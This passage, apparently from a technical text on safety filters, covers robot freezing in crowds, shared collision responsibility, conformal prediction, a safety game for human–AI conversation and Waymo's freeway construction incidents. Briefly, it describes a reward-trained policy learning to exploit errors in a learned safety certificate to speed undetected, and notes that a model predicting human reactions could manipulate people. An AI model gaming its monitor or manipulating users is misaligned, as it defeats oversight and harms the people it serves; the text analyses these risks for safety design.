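The harm from a wrong assumption also varies. If the follower is 1 m behind and the leader brakes at 10 m/s² instead of 8, the cars collide after one second at a relative speed of 2 m/s. If the follower is 5 m behind and the leader stops instantly, for example by hitting a lorry, the follower crashes at 17.9 m/s.

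The bound D(x) is part of the system's operational design domain, the stated conditions under which its guarantee is meant to hold. Bajcsy and Fisac note that in aircraft collision avoidance, the domain specifies how much thrust and what angle of attack each aircraft can use. Physics limits what an aircraft can do but does not determine whether a driver will give way.

### The freezing robot problem

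If the bound is wide enough, the system may have no useful safe action left. Suppose a 5 m long car wants to merge into a lane where everyone travels at 20 m/s. If the driver ahead might stop instantly, the car needs 25 m in front of it to stop. If the driver behind might brake at only 5 m/s², that driver needs 40 m to stop, 15 m more than the car, so the car also needs 15 m behind it. The gap between the two other cars must be at least 45 m. If the driver behind might not brake at all, no gap is long enough, and the car can never merge. In Bajcsy's lecture, a robot car with a worst-case safety strategy aborts a merge even though the human driver yields.

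*Robot navigation in dense human crowds* calls this the freezing robot problem. Once the surroundings become complex enough, the planner classifies every path forward as unsafe, and the robot stops or makes unnecessary manoeuvres. *Interactive Control and Decision-Making for Multi-Robots Systems* (Lyu, 2024) describes a milder form, in which a self-driving car slows down for a merging vehicle that is still far away.

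The problem is severe in a crowd. Suppose a robot moves at 1 m/s and can brake at 2 m/s², so it stops in half a second after travelling 0.25 m. A person walking towards it at 1.5 m/s covers 0.75 m in that time, so the robot needs 1 m of clear space ahead. In a crowd with one person per square metre, people are about 1 m apart and someone is almost always closer than that to the robot, so it can only move very slowly or stand still.

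Even a stationary robot fails a strict worst-case safety test, because someone could walk into it. A designer can avoid this by counting only collisions that happen while the robot is moving. Stopping then always counts as safe, but it may be the only action that does. According to *Frozone* (2020), which presents a method for navigating crowds, a robot that halts or oscillates in this way may never reach its goal and may still end up in a collision.

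More accurate forecasts alone are not always enough to prevent freezing. *Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost in Dense Pedestrian Crowds* (2018) attributes freezing partly to overcautious forecasts that together block every path. It also repeats an argument that even perfect forecasts of each person are not enough without a model of cooperation. A dense stream of pedestrians may contain no gap wide enough for the robot until it edges forward and people step aside. A planner that treats their paths as fixed cannot find this gap.

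*Motion Planning in Dynamic Environments* (2026), a survey, reports that planners trained by reinforcement learning still often freeze in crowds. Some methods predict where the robot is likely to get stuck and steer it away, while others change the training reward to encourage bolder movement. *Frozone* is designed to reduce freezing at densities of up to one person per square metre without assuming that people cooperate. Steering around congestion is less useful when the only route leads through it.

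### Guarding only against likely reactions

A system can freeze less often if it guards only against reactions that are likely enough under a model of human behaviour. In the version Bajcsy describes, D(x) contains the actions whose predicted probability is at least some threshold ε. The prediction can also depend on the robot's own plan, since a driver may slow down for a car that is clearly starting to merge.

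Such a model can fail when people behave unlike those in its training data. Bajcsy therefore presents a method that widens the bound when the model predicts badly. The method makes the probability of an action proportional to e^(βR), where R is how good the action is for the person according to the model, and β is the confidence placed in the model. If β is zero, all actions are equally likely and the robot guards against all of them.

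For example, suppose another driver can yield, hold speed or speed up, with R equal to 2, 1 and 0 respectively. With β = 3, the probabilities are 95%, 4.7% and 0.2%. If the robot assigns a 99% probability to β = 3 and 1% to β = 0, the probability that the driver speeds up is about 0.6%. This is below a threshold of 1%, so the robot does not guard against it. Now suppose the driver holds speed instead of yielding. By Bayes' rule, the probability that β = 0 rises from 1% to about 7%, and the probability of speeding up rises to 2.4%. The robot then includes speeding up in the bound.

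Here the robot receives a warning before the dangerous action, but a driver might yield at first and then suddenly accelerate. If each encounter has a 0.6% chance of unexpected acceleration, the chance of it happening at least once in 100 independent encounters is about 45%. A warning can also come too late, because widening the bound shrinks the viability kernel and may leave the car outside it.

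### Sharing responsibility for avoidance

Drivers rely on one another to avoid collisions. Cosner, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Responsibility Allocations for Safe Human-Robot Interaction with Applications to Autonomous Driving*, build this into a control barrier function. A worst-case filter requires dh/dt ≥ −α(h) for every possible action of the others. Cosner and colleagues instead divide the requirement among the N agents. Agent i must satisfy

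cᵢ + (1/N)(α(h) + ∇h · f(x)) ≥ γᵢ(x),

where cᵢ is the direct effect of its own action on dh/dt. A positive γᵢ gives the agent more than an even share of the responsibility, and a negative one gives it less. The γᵢ must add up to zero or more. Adding the N conditions then gives the ordinary barrier condition for the whole group, so h stays at zero or above if every agent satisfies its own condition.

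Suppose two robots that can change to any velocity instantly approach each other along a line. Let h be the distance between them, currently 4 m, and let α(h) = 0.5h. The barrier condition allows the distance to shrink at up to 2 m/s. An even split allows each robot to approach at 1 m/s. With γ = 0.5 for the first robot and −0.5 for the second, the limits are 0.5 and 1.5 m/s. If the first robot assumes the second may approach at 3 m/s, it must retreat at 1 m/s.

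Sharing responsibility for avoiding a collision fails if the other agent ignores its part. Under an even split, the first robot slows as the distance shrinks, but the rule never makes it retreat. If the second robot keeps coming at 3 m/s, it runs into the first.

Cosner and colleagues learned the shares from recordings of driving in Boston. Their model gives drivers more responsibility for vehicles ahead than for those behind, and gives a car waiting at an intersection more responsibility than one already crossing. The recordings do not show the shares directly, because a driver who slows down may be making room for someone or may simply want to drive slowly. The training method therefore favours the largest shares consistent with what the drivers did.

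They then used three versions of the rule as safety filters in 120 simulated ten-second traffic scenes. They made the driving policy reckless by adding 1 m/s² to its acceleration, so that the filters would have something to correct.

| Measure | Worst case | Even split | Learned shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded human driving that breaks the rule | 44.0% | 8.1% | 9.5% |
| Safety violations in simulation | 0.8% | 2.5% | 0.8% |
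| Time spent off the road | 1.5% | 0.6% | 0.5% |
| Distance score (higher means further) | 290 | 309 | 308 |

The worst-case rule conflicts with much of what human drivers do, and it led the car off the road more often. The evidence on safety is weaker, because the violation rates correspond to one scene in 120 for both the worst-case and learned rules and three in 120 for the even split, a difference that could easily be chance.

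*Capability-Aware Heterogeneous Control Barrier Functions for Decentralized Multi-Robot Safe Navigation* (2026) points out that an even split can also assign a robot more avoidance than it can perform. Suppose two vehicles must together accelerate apart at 6 m/s², but one of them can contribute only 2 m/s². An even split requires 3 m/s² from each and fails, although the other vehicle could supply the remaining 4 m/s². The paper's method measures how hard each robot can accelerate away from the other and keeps each robot's share within that limit.

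The right share of responsibility may also be uncertain. When two drivers reach a narrow gap together, either may give way, and a single average share describes neither outcome. Remy, Chang and Leung (2026), in *Learning Probabilistic Responsibility Allocations for Multi-Agent Interactions*, therefore learn a probability distribution over shares from driving data. They have no true shares to compare it with, so they can only check whether the learned shares reproduce the drivers' accelerations and steering. Different combinations of shares and intentions could produce the same movements.

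### Adjusting caution to observed behaviour

A robot can also adjust how cautious it is in response to its neighbours' behaviour. *Rate-Tunable Control Barrier Functions* (Parwana and Panagou, 2023) does this by changing the barrier parameter α, which limits how quickly the robot may let its safety margin h shrink. A neighbour counts as cooperative at a given moment if its motion does not reduce h. The robot calculates a trust score from how easily it can satisfy its own barrier condition given the neighbour's motion, and from whether the neighbour is moving in a safer direction than expected. It raises α when the score is positive and lowers it when the score is negative.

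In the example with two robots 4 m apart, if the second robot stands still and α = 0.5 per second, the first may approach at 2 m/s. If the first robot's trust in the second raises α to 1 per second, the first may approach at 4 m/s.

Parwana and Panagou also simulated online tuning without the trust score, for a vehicle between two others as the gap between those two shrank. In some runs with fixed parameters, the controller reached a point where no action satisfied all its conditions, but with tuning it found one throughout the 5.5-second runs they show. The controller was given the other vehicles' motion in advance, so the test does not show how well the method works when they move unexpectedly.

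The trust-based version assumes that each robot observes its neighbours' positions and velocities perfectly, and that there is a known limit on how much a neighbour's velocity can change between two checks. The score describes only motion, so a neighbour that swerves to avoid a third robot may look uncooperative. A neighbour can also cooperate for a while and then stop. When h reaches zero, the robot must retreat as fast as its neighbour advances, whatever α is, so a robot with a top speed of 1 m/s cannot escape a neighbour approaching at 3 m/s.

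### When a new policy changes the data

Engineers can estimate D(x) from recordings of how people behave around the system, but a new policy can change that behaviour. Suppose a car has always passed a crossing slowly. Its recordings show pedestrians staying close to their predicted paths, so the engineers allow it to drive faster and closer to them. The pedestrians react to the change, and the old recordings no longer describe how they behave. New recordings would give a new bound, which would lead the engineers to change the policy, and the pedestrians' behaviour would change again.

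This affects conformal prediction, a common way to turn past errors into a bound. For each recorded run, engineers measure the largest distance between a person's predicted and actual positions. With 1,000 runs and a target of 90%, they use the 901st smallest of these errors as the radius. The person in the next run will stay within this radius of the predicted positions with a probability of at least 90%, regardless of how the errors are distributed, provided that the old and new runs are exchangeable. This means that shuffling their order would not change their joint probability. Exchangeability generally fails when the new runs use a different policy.

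Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*, address this by changing the policy in stages. In each episode, the system carries out the same plan many times and measures q, the radius that covers the required share of prediction errors. It then chooses a radius for the next plan that satisfies

r_next ≥ q + β‖π_next − π‖.

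The last factor is the largest difference between the old and new plans' actions at any step. The constant β limits how far other people's paths can shift per unit of this difference. The method is called adversarially robust conformal prediction because it allows for the worst shift within this limit.

There is still a circle here, since the new plan depends on the new radius. One version of the algorithm searches for the smallest radius that satisfies the inequality. A faster version uses a constant κ, which limits how far people's paths can shift for each metre by which the radius changes. If κ is below 1, the answer is

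r_next = (q + κr)/(1 + κ) if q ≤ r, and

r_next = (q − κr)/(1 − κ) if q > r.

For example, suppose the current radius is 2 m, the measured errors require 0.8 m, and κ = 0.25. The next radius is 1.04 m. The extra 0.24 m covers the change in behaviour that may result from shrinking the radius by 0.96 m. If the measured errors had required 2.3 m, the next radius would be 2.4 m.

In the experiments, the target was safety in at least 90% of runs, with at most a 5% chance per episode that the calibration would miss this target. In the first experiment, a simulated car had to stay at least 0.8 units from a pedestrian for 50 steps. The pedestrian moved away as the car approached, but the predictor ignored this reaction. Each plan ran 1,000 times.

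Both versions of the algorithm reduced the radius from its cautious starting value to about 0.78. The pedestrian stayed within it at the target rate throughout, and the car's plan scored better on the planning objective. When the researchers recalibrated without the allowance for changed behaviour, the share of pedestrians within the radius dropped to nearly zero in the early episodes and recovered once the radius settled. Two rules that kept using the initial measurement settled on a radius of about 0.54. Their plans scored better on the objective, but almost no pedestrians stayed within the radius.

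These failures show that the old error bounds were wrong, but they do not mean the car hit nearly every pedestrian. The simulated pedestrian left the predicted region by moving away from the car, which often made a collision less likely. A pedestrian who sped up to cross first would be a harder test.

In the second experiment, a quadcopter flew among five others. Over five updates, the radius fell from 8 m to about 1 m, and the quadcopter made better progress towards its goals. But all four rules compared, including those without a valid guarantee, avoided every collision. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues attribute this to the other quadcopters, which had learned to avoid collisions themselves. The experiment therefore supports the claim about efficiency more than the one about safety.

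The theory assumes that a small change in the plan causes only a proportionate change in other people's paths. This assumption can fail because a pedestrian's decision to wait or cross can flip abruptly, and a slightly faster car may then meet someone several metres from where they would otherwise have been. The β given by the general formula can also grow quickly with time. If each step can amplify a difference in the pedestrian's position by 10%, the formula multiplies the effect of a change by more than 1,000 over 50 steps.

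The radius has been proven to converge only if κ is below 1/3, but the quadcopter experiment used 0.6. The safety guarantee covers one episode at a time. If calibration has a 5% chance of failing in each episode, adding those chances over 20 episodes gives a bound of 100%, which guarantees nothing about the 20 episodes together. The system also fixes its plan before each run and does not react to the pedestrian during the run, so it loses the main advantage of closed-loop control.

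### The human–AI game

Bajcsy and Fisac apply the safety game to conversations. Because the AI system cannot observe the person's beliefs and intentions, the game uses the system's internal state z, which represents the conversation and anything else it has observed. After the AI's action a, the person's action d and a new observation o, this state becomes f(z, a, d, o).

The AI maintains a set D(z) of actions the person might take, given everything represented in z. The Isaacs equation becomes

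V(z) = max over a of min over d in D(z) of min{ℓ(z), E[V(f(z, a, d, o))]},

where E is the average over possible observations. This average weakens the result. Suppose an action leads to a value of 1 with a probability of 90% and to −5 otherwise. The average is 0.4, which counts as safe, although one time in ten the system ends up in a state from which it cannot guarantee safety. A guarantee that failure never happens would need the worst observation instead of the average.

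The game also requires a failure set. Bajcsy and Fisac describe four ways to specify one, depending on whether a need is shared or individual and whether anyone states it.

| | Stated | Unstated |
|---|---|---|
| Common to everyone | Factory rules, such as a written list of forbidden harms | Common sense, such as the need not to be electrocuted |
| Particular to one person | Direct feedback, such as telling the system about an allergy | Need reading, such as noticing that a topic distresses someone |

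Factory rules are the easiest to inspect but cannot list every hazard. As a source of common sense, Bajcsy and Fisac suggest asking a language model whether a situation is dangerous, and offer a few GPT-4 answers as anecdotal evidence that this can work. Direct feedback can arrive too late. If a user mentions a nut allergy after the assistant has ordered a meal that it cannot cancel, the failure set grows and the system may already be outside its new kernel. Inferring a person's needs relies on guesses that the person may never have a chance to correct.

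With these ingredients, the safety filter theorem still holds. If the fallback is safe from the starting state and the monitor is accurate, the AI's internal state never enters the inferred failure set, whatever the person does within D(z). The theorem does not cover a person who acts outside D(z), or harm that the AI fails to recognise.

### Does a worst-case person leave any safe reply?

If D(z) contains everything a person could physically do, it includes actions that injure them whatever the chatbot writes. V is then negative in every state and the kernel is empty, so the theorem never applies. This is the conversational form of the freezing robot problem, and refusing to answer does not help because the person can still act.

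Bajcsy and Fisac therefore allow narrower bounds. For example, a designer could exclude actions that a person knows are harmful. Suppose a user asks how to clear a blocked drain and does not know that mixing bleach with an acidic drain cleaner releases toxic gas. The table shows which replies are safe under three assumptions about the user.

| Reply | User may do anything | User avoids known dangers | User does only what the reply says |
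|---|---|---|---|
| Recommends the cleaner | unsafe | unsafe | safe |
| Recommends it and warns against bleach | unsafe | safe | safe |
| Refuses | unsafe | unsafe | safe |

The replies differ in safety only under the middle assumption. In that case, a warning makes the conversation safe by changing what the user knows, as it would for the child with the metal bowl. Refusing is unsafe because the user may mix the two products without knowing the danger.

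But this assumption makes it easy to overestimate safety. A system could attach a warning to every message and treat each danger as known, even if the user never reads the warnings. The assumption also excludes people who intend to harm themselves, who may need protection most. A designer who includes them has to change the failure set instead, for instance by counting only harm that the AI's reply made more likely. Lyu proposes a similar test for robots, comparing the outcome with what would have happened if the robot had not taken a particular action. For a conversation, this comparison requires predicting what the person would have done after a different reply, which nobody can observe.

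The bound is also hard to construct. Bajcsy and Fisac suggest that a language model could generate many hypothetical replies from the user, but a sample may not include every reply the user could give. If a dangerous reaction appears on average once in 1,000 samples, a set of 100 will miss it about 90% of the time. They expect safety assurances to be statistical for the foreseeable future, and acknowledge that these leave room for rare disasters.

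They also warn that a system that can predict how people respond over a long conversation could manipulate them. They think the safety game reduces this risk because it accounts for all plausible reactions without estimating which is most likely. This protection is limited because a developer who has trained a model of human reactions for the filter could also use that model to persuade people.

Parts of the proposal now exist. Bajcsy's lecture describes a robot that accepts feedback in ordinary language. When a user tells it to avoid an area surrounded by caution tape, an image-recognition model finds the tape, the robot adds the area to its failure set, and a Hamilton–Jacobi solver updates the safe set. This works for hazards that a camera can locate, but not for hazards such as a topic that distresses someone. For language-model agents, researchers have since developed a guardrail called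 ReGuard.

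## What is a guarantee worth when the model is wrong or learned?

Every safety theorem in the preceding sections has conditions. The braking car is safe at 20 m/s with a gap of 25 m if its brakes deliver 8 m/s², the traffic stays where it is, and its gap and speed readings are correct. If one of these conditions fails, the theorem is still true, but it no longer applies to the car.

### Stating the conditions

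According to Hsu and colleagues, a guarantee specifies the conditions under which a system will not suffer a particular kind of catastrophe. Critics sometimes object that engineers who look for guarantees are chasing absolute safety, which nobody can achieve, but Hsu and colleagues call this a misinterpretation.

Vehicle engineers call these conditions the operational design domain. *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023), a glossary entry from the British standards body BSI, mentions restrictions on weather, geography, time of day, traffic and road features. An ISO vocabulary entry, *operational design domain*, gives the example of a feature meant only for freeways with slow traffic, fair weather, good lane markings and no construction. In the running example, the domain might include speeds up to 20 m/s, brakes that deliver at least 6.4 m/s², and sensors that detect stopped traffic from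 50 m away.

Under guidance from the University of York, developers should show that a vehicle is safe inside its domain, detects when the domain's conditions no longer hold, and then reaches a safe state. The vehicle has to detect the change early because worse conditions shrink the viability kernel. If a wet road limits the car's braking to 4 m/s², the car must detect this at least 50 m from the traffic.

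Regulators also use these domains. The California DMV requires most manufacturers to certify at least 50,000 autonomous test miles throughout the intended domain before they deploy a vehicle. That much driving can expose common problems but not rare ones. If no serious incident occurs in n miles, we can be 95% confident only that the rate is below about 3/n per mile, or one incident per 17,000 miles after 50,000 miles of testing. Cruise estimated that a collision like the one in San Francisco could recur every 10 million to 100 million miles.

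### Waymo's freeway restriction

On 11 November 2026, an order from the California DMV took effect that bars the robotaxi company Waymo from operating or testing driverless vehicles on the state's freeways. On 5 November, three Waymo cars had entered an active construction closure on U.S. Route 101 near Burlingame, according to the Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). The next day, another Waymo car tried to get past Highway Patrol vehicles holding back traffic on Highway 280. The DMV called Waymo's driverless freeway operations an "imminent hazard" because its cars had repeatedly entered construction zones with workers and equipment present. Waymo replied that nobody was hurt and nothing was hit in the Route 101 closure. It also temporarily restricted its freeway driving in other states.

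Similar incidents had occurred in the spring. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo submitted to NHTSA, lists six events in Phoenix in April in which cars drove past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had made operational changes. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into freeway lanes with active construction. Waymo restricted freeway driving again and recalled the software on 3,871 vehicles. The new software was meant to recognise construction zones better, give them more weight relative to other hazards, and slow down when a zone seemed likely. Waymo began to resume freeway driving on 25 June and had updated every vehicle capable of driverless operation by 29 June.

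The recall report attributes the May events to a failure to recognise the construction zone, to giving too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, or to both. With the first fault, even a good rule about closures doesn't help, because the car can't apply it to a closure it hasn't recognised. With the second, the car recognises the closure but enters anyway because its priorities are in the wrong order. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026) reports a DMV statement that the November incidents followed earlier restrictions and corrective actions. Those corrections did not end the incursions, but the statement gives no cause for the November incidents, so it is unclear whether the same faults were responsible.

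### Every disturbance, or most of them

A robust guarantee holds for every sequence of disturbances from the bounded set D. A probabilistic guarantee assumes a probability distribution over disturbances and allows a chance of up to δ that the system fails at some point during the run.

Suppose the road is dry on 99% of trips, wet on 0.95% and icy on 0.05%, and the car can brake at 8, 4 and 1 m/s² respectively. The car does not know which kind of road it is on.

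| Guarantee | Gap needed at 20 m/s |
|---|---|
| Safe on at least 99% of trips | 25 m |
| Safe on at least 99.9% of trips | 50 m |
| Safe on every trip | 200 m |

The robust guarantee requires a gap eight times as long as the weakest probabilistic one does, because it must cover a condition that occurs on one trip in 2,000. But a car that keeps a gap of only 25 m meets the 99% target even though it can never stop in time on a wet or icy road. Hsu and colleagues warn that a system can fail systematically in rare conditions and still count as statistically safe. They consider probabilistic guarantees suitable for a robot vacuum cleaner, whose occasional failures may be acceptable, but see serious problems with relying on them for cars.

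Some methods limit the probability of failure at each step separately, which is a weaker guarantee because small risks add up over a run. An hour of driving at ten decisions per second has 36,000 steps, so keeping the hour's risk below 1% requires a limit of about 0.00003% per step. Over an unlimited run, no constant nonzero risk per step is small enough. *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* defines safety over only a finite number of steps for a related reason, since its model allows random disturbances of any size.

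A guarantee's value also depends on how often its conditions hold. Let q be the probability that a trip violates them at some point. Since the guarantee doesn't cover such a trip, the total risk can be as high as

δ + q.

In the example, a robust guarantee for dry roads has δ = 0 but q = 1%, so it limits the total risk to 1%. A probabilistic guarantee for all three kinds of road with δ = 0.1% limits the total risk to 0.1% if the assumed frequencies are right.

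### Learning that the road is icy

A system can also revise its assumptions while it operates. Wang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Online Adaptive Probabilistic Safety Certificate with Language Guidance*, do this for a car that has to stay in its lane without knowing how much grip the road offers. Let Ψ(k) be the probability, given the car's current beliefs about grip, that it will stay in its lane for the next T steps under its ordinary controller. If the target probability is 1 − ε, the controller may take an action only if

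E[Ψ(k+1)] − Ψ(k) ≥ −a(Ψ(k) − (1 − ε)),

where E is the average over what might happen next, a is a constant between 0 and 1, and a step lasts one unit of time. This is a barrier condition that applies to a probability instead of a distance. With a target of 90%, a current probability of 96% and a = 0.5, an action may lower the probability by at most three percentage points on average. The expected spare probability therefore shrinks by at most half at each step and never becomes negative. Wang and colleagues prove on this basis that the expected value of Ψ stays at or above the target at every step.

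The theorem covers each window of T steps, not the whole drive. If the car had an independent 10% chance of leaving its lane in each window, it would have a 65% chance of leaving at least once in ten consecutive windows. The theorem also assumes that an action satisfying the condition always exists. After an irreversible failure, no such action exists, because Ψ stays at zero while the condition requires it to rise. The method therefore suits recoverable failures, such as drifting out of a lane, better than fatal crashes.

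The car represents its belief about the friction coefficient by a mean and a standard deviation, and each measurement shifts the mean. The smaller the initial standard deviation, the more slowly the mean shifts. Suppose the true coefficient is 0.35, the car starts with an estimate of 0.9, and every measurement reads exactly 0.35, although the car assumes a measurement error of 0.3. If the initial standard deviation is also 0.3, ten measurements bring the estimate down to 0.4. If it is only 0.05, this takes 360 measurements. Until then, the car underestimates its stopping distance, which at 20 m/s is about 23 m with a coefficient of 0.9 and about 58 m with 0.35.

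In 30 simulations on icy roads with a target of 90%, Wang and colleagues' controller stayed above the target however far ahead it planned. Two other controllers kept the car in its lane when they planned 20 steps ahead, but not 10. In another test, a language model set up the controller from instructions that wrongly described an icy road as dry. The average starting estimates of friction were between 0.82 and 0.90, and measurements reduced them to about 0.35. The car stayed safe in 94–100% of these runs, depending on the language model. But the simulated car receives noisy measurements of friction directly, whereas a real car has to infer friction from how its tyres behave, and gentle driving reveals little about how they will grip in an emergency stop.

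### Room for measurement errors

Even with a perfect model of the brakes, a car may misjudge its own state. Let x be the true state and x̂ the estimate, which may be off by up to ε. If the barrier function h changes by at most L per unit of distance between states, then

h(x) ≥ h(x̂) − Lε.

The car can therefore be sure that it is in the safe set if

h(x̂) ≥ Lε.

For the car, h = p − v²/16. An error of 1 m in the gap changes h by 1 m, and an error of 1 m/s in the speed changes it by about v/8 metres. At speeds up to 24 m/s, this gives L = √(1 + 3²) ≈ 3.2. Suppose the estimate x̂ may be off by 1, where a metre of gap and 1 m/s of speed each count as one unit. Then h(x̂) must be at least 3.2 m, so the gap the car needs at 20 m/s grows from 25 m to 28.2 m. Halving the error would reduce the required gap to 26.6 m. Using a single L for all speeds makes the margin larger than necessary at low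 speed, since at 5 m/s the same error changes h by only about 1.2 m.

This margin ensures that the car is safe now. To keep it safe, the filter must also choose an action that satisfies the barrier condition in every state consistent with the measurements. Engineers call such a condition measurement-robust. Suppose the estimated gap is 40 m, the estimated speed is 20 m/s, and α is 1. If the estimates are exact, the car must brake at 2 m/s² or harder. If the gap may be 1 m smaller and the speed 0.5 m/s higher, it must brake at about 3 m/s² or harder. Delays also cause errors. At 20 m/s, a distance reading that is 0.1 seconds old overstates the gap by 2 m.

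### Input-to-state safety

A robust guarantee no longer holds once a disturbance exceeds the assumed bound. Input-to-state safety gives a more gradual guarantee. It limits how far the system can leave the safe set, and this limit grows with the size of the disturbance.

Suppose a filter enforces the usual barrier condition, but a disturbance it does not know about lowers the rate of change of h by up to w. Then

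dh/dt ≥ −αh − w.

When h reaches −w/α, the right side is zero, so h cannot fall any further. A system that starts in the safe set therefore stays in the slightly larger set where

h ≥ −w/α.

In a simple example, a small robot can change its velocity instantly, and h is its distance from a line on the floor. If α is 1 per second and a draught pushes the robot towards the line at 0.1 m/s, the robot can cross the line by up to 10 cm. At that point, the filter commands a retreat at 0.1 m/s, which cancels the drift. A draught twice as strong can push the robot up to 20 cm past the line. If a wall stands 30 cm beyond the line, neither draught makes the robot hit it. If the wall is right at the line, even the weaker draught could push the robot into it, so the designer still needs some idea of the largest likely disturbance.

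The filter must also have enough control left to correct the system. A car at the edge of its kernel has none, because it is already braking as hard as it can, and any loss of braking leads to a collision. A car whose barrier function assumes 6.4 m/s² but whose brakes can deliver 8 m/s² has some braking in reserve. Input-to-state safety helps little when failure is all or nothing, as when an agent deletes the only copy of a database.

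### Errors in a learned certificate

Engineers often train a neural network to approximate the safety value function or a barrier function when they cannot compute it exactly. Labeling a safe state unsafe merely makes the filter too cautious, but labeling a doomed state safe breaks the proof, which requires every approved action to lead to a state from which the fallback works. One such error is enough if the system can reach the mislabeled state. The discount that makes these functions learnable already shifts their errors toward labeling doomed states safe, as explained in an earlier section.

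If the error were known to be at most e everywhere, the filter could treat a state as safe only if its learned value is at least e. But tests on sampled states usually measure typical errors, and the largest error may occur between the samples or in states the training data never covered.

A small average error also gives little protection when another program searches for actions that the network labels safe. Suppose the car is 25 m from the traffic, so that the highest safe speed is 20 m/s. A network estimates the safety value at every speed in steps of 0.1 m/s, with independent errors that have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1 m. At 20.5 m/s, the true value is about −1.3 m, and the network has a 10% chance of labelling this speed safe. But if a driving policy picks the highest speed that the network labels safe, its choice is unsafe 79% of the time, because the network only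 has to mislabel one of the speeds above 20 m/s.

A policy that learns through reward has the same incentive, because it reaches its destination sooner if it breaks the speed limit without the network detecting it. Real networks make similar errors in neighbouring states, so there are fewer independent errors for a policy to find, but each may cover a wider range of speeds. More training can make the policy better at finding these errors.

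### Treating uncertainty as failure

*Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* describes Dyna-SAuR, an algorithm that keeps a robot away from states where its model's predictions are uncertain. The algorithm trains several neural networks on the same data to predict what the robot will do next. Their predictions tend to differ more where data is scarce, so Dyna-SAuR classifies a combination of state and action as certain if the disagreement is below a threshold. It then trains a safety filter inside the learned model, with a penalty whenever the simulated robot enters a failure state or an uncertain one.

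A second program learns the task while this filter restricts its actions, first in the model and then on the actual system. The new data leaves fewer states uncertain, so the next filter can be less restrictive, and the cycle repeats. The algorithm needs a definition of failure and some initial data, but no equations of motion.

The paper tests Dyna-SAuR on a simulated cart that must balance a pole while it travels to a target, and on a simulated two-legged walker with 17 state variables and six controls. Averaged over ten training runs, Dyna-SAuR had at least a hundred times fewer failures than each of three other methods. On the cart, it failed at most once in any run. It earned at least as much reward as the two competing methods designed for safety, but less than a method with no safety mechanism. The failure counts exclude any failures that occurred while collecting each method's initial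 data.

The walker's performance soon stopped improving, and the paper suggests that the algorithm explores inefficiently when there are many state variables. The paper also acknowledges that safety in the model carries over to the real system only as far as the model is accurate in the region it treats as certain. Agreement between networks is an imperfect sign of accuracy. If none of them was trained on wet-road data, they may all predict the same braking on a wet road as on a dry one.

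### Checking a learned escape

When the equations of motion are known, an unproven neural network can serve as the fallback, because the filter simulates its escape before relying on it. *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (Yun, Li and Azizan, 2026) uses such a fallback in a method called PS2-RL. The method starts with a small region around a resting point or steady motion, where a simple controller provably keeps the system safe. A neural network learns to bring the system into this region from elsewhere. The network scores β^N, with β just below 1, if the system arrives safely after N steps, and zero if it fails on the way, so the network learns to prefer fast escapes.

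While the system runs, a safety layer allows only actions that keep such an escape available. A second neural network learns the task with this layer in place.

Yun and colleagues tested PS2-RL on two simulated tasks, both designed so that following the desired path exactly would break the safety rule. A vehicle had to follow a path that swings 2.5 m to each side while staying within 1.8 m of the centre. A quadrotor with ten state variables had to fly a vertical loop that reaches 3.5 m under a ceiling of 3 m. They trained each method ten times and ran 1,000 tests after each training run. The table shows the typical distance from the desired path (only the sideways distance for the vehicle) and the share of tests without a violation.

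| Method | Vehicle: distance | Vehicle: safe | Quadrotor: distance | Quadrotor: safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low penalty for violations | 0.53 m | 1.8% | 1.00 m | 47.3% |
| High penalty for violations | 1.11 m | 100% | 1.14 m | 99.9% |
| Control barrier function | 1.75 m | 100% | 3.71 m | 100% |
| PS2-RL, hand-designed escape | 0.97 m | 100% | 1.34 m | 100% |
| PS2-RL, learned escape | 0.53 m | 100% | 0.59 m | 100% |

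The learned escape works from more states than the hand-designed one. For the quadrotor, it succeeded from 84% of the states relevant to the task, compared with 60% for the hand-designed escape. Near the ceiling, the figures were 69% and 36%. For the vehicle, whose kernel is small enough to compute on a grid, Yun and colleagues found that a learned escape with more time to finish covered 98% of the kernel in the slice they examined.

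The guarantee comes from the layer, not the trained policy. When Yun and colleagues removed the layer from the quadrotor after training, no test was safe. When they attached it only after training, every test was safe, but the quadrotor followed its path 41–45% less accurately.

PS2-RL's proof assumes exactly known equations of motion and no disturbances. If the simulated escape brakes at 8 m/s² from 20 m/s, the car stops in 25 m, so a 25 m gap counts as safe. A car whose brakes deliver only 7 m/s² needs 28.6 m. PS2-RL eliminates the risk from a badly learned escape but not the risk from a wrong model. Dyna-SAuR, which learns its model, has a weaker guarantee but needs less prior knowledge.

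### When different states look the same

When a robot has camera images but no list of positions and speeds, a neural network called an encoder can compress the images into a short list of numbers, or code. Engineers can then search these codes for a safe set, called a latent safe set.

Let E(x) be the code for state x, and let Z be the set of codes that the filter counts as safe. Suppose the filter succeeds in keeping the code in Z at every step. The real system is then safe if no failure state has a code in Z:

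E(x) ∉ Z for every x in F.

If the system entered a failure state, its code at that moment would be outside Z, which contradicts our assumption. If the condition does not hold, some failure state shares its code with a state that the filter counts as safe, and the filter cannot tell the two apart, however accurately it computes everything else. Cruise's robotaxi had this problem when a person was trapped under it.

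Keeping the code in Z is a separate problem. Suppose the encoder receives one image at a time, which shows the gap but not the speed. A gap of 45 m then has the same code whether the car is moving at 20 m/s and can stop in 25 m, or is moving at 30 m/s and needs 56 m. If the filter's model of how codes change is based on the slower car, it will predict a safe stop for both. Giving the encoder two successive images can solve this, because the change in the gap reveals the speed.

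If some safe and unsafe states still share a code, the filter can treat that code as unsafe. For example, if the code records the gap to the car ahead rounded to the nearest metre, a code of 0 covers both a gap of 0.4 m and a collision in which the cars overlap by 0.4 m, so the filter should exclude it. The car then loses half a metre of room. If the code omits something essential, such as whether there is a person in the road, the same rule may exclude so many codes that the car cannot move.

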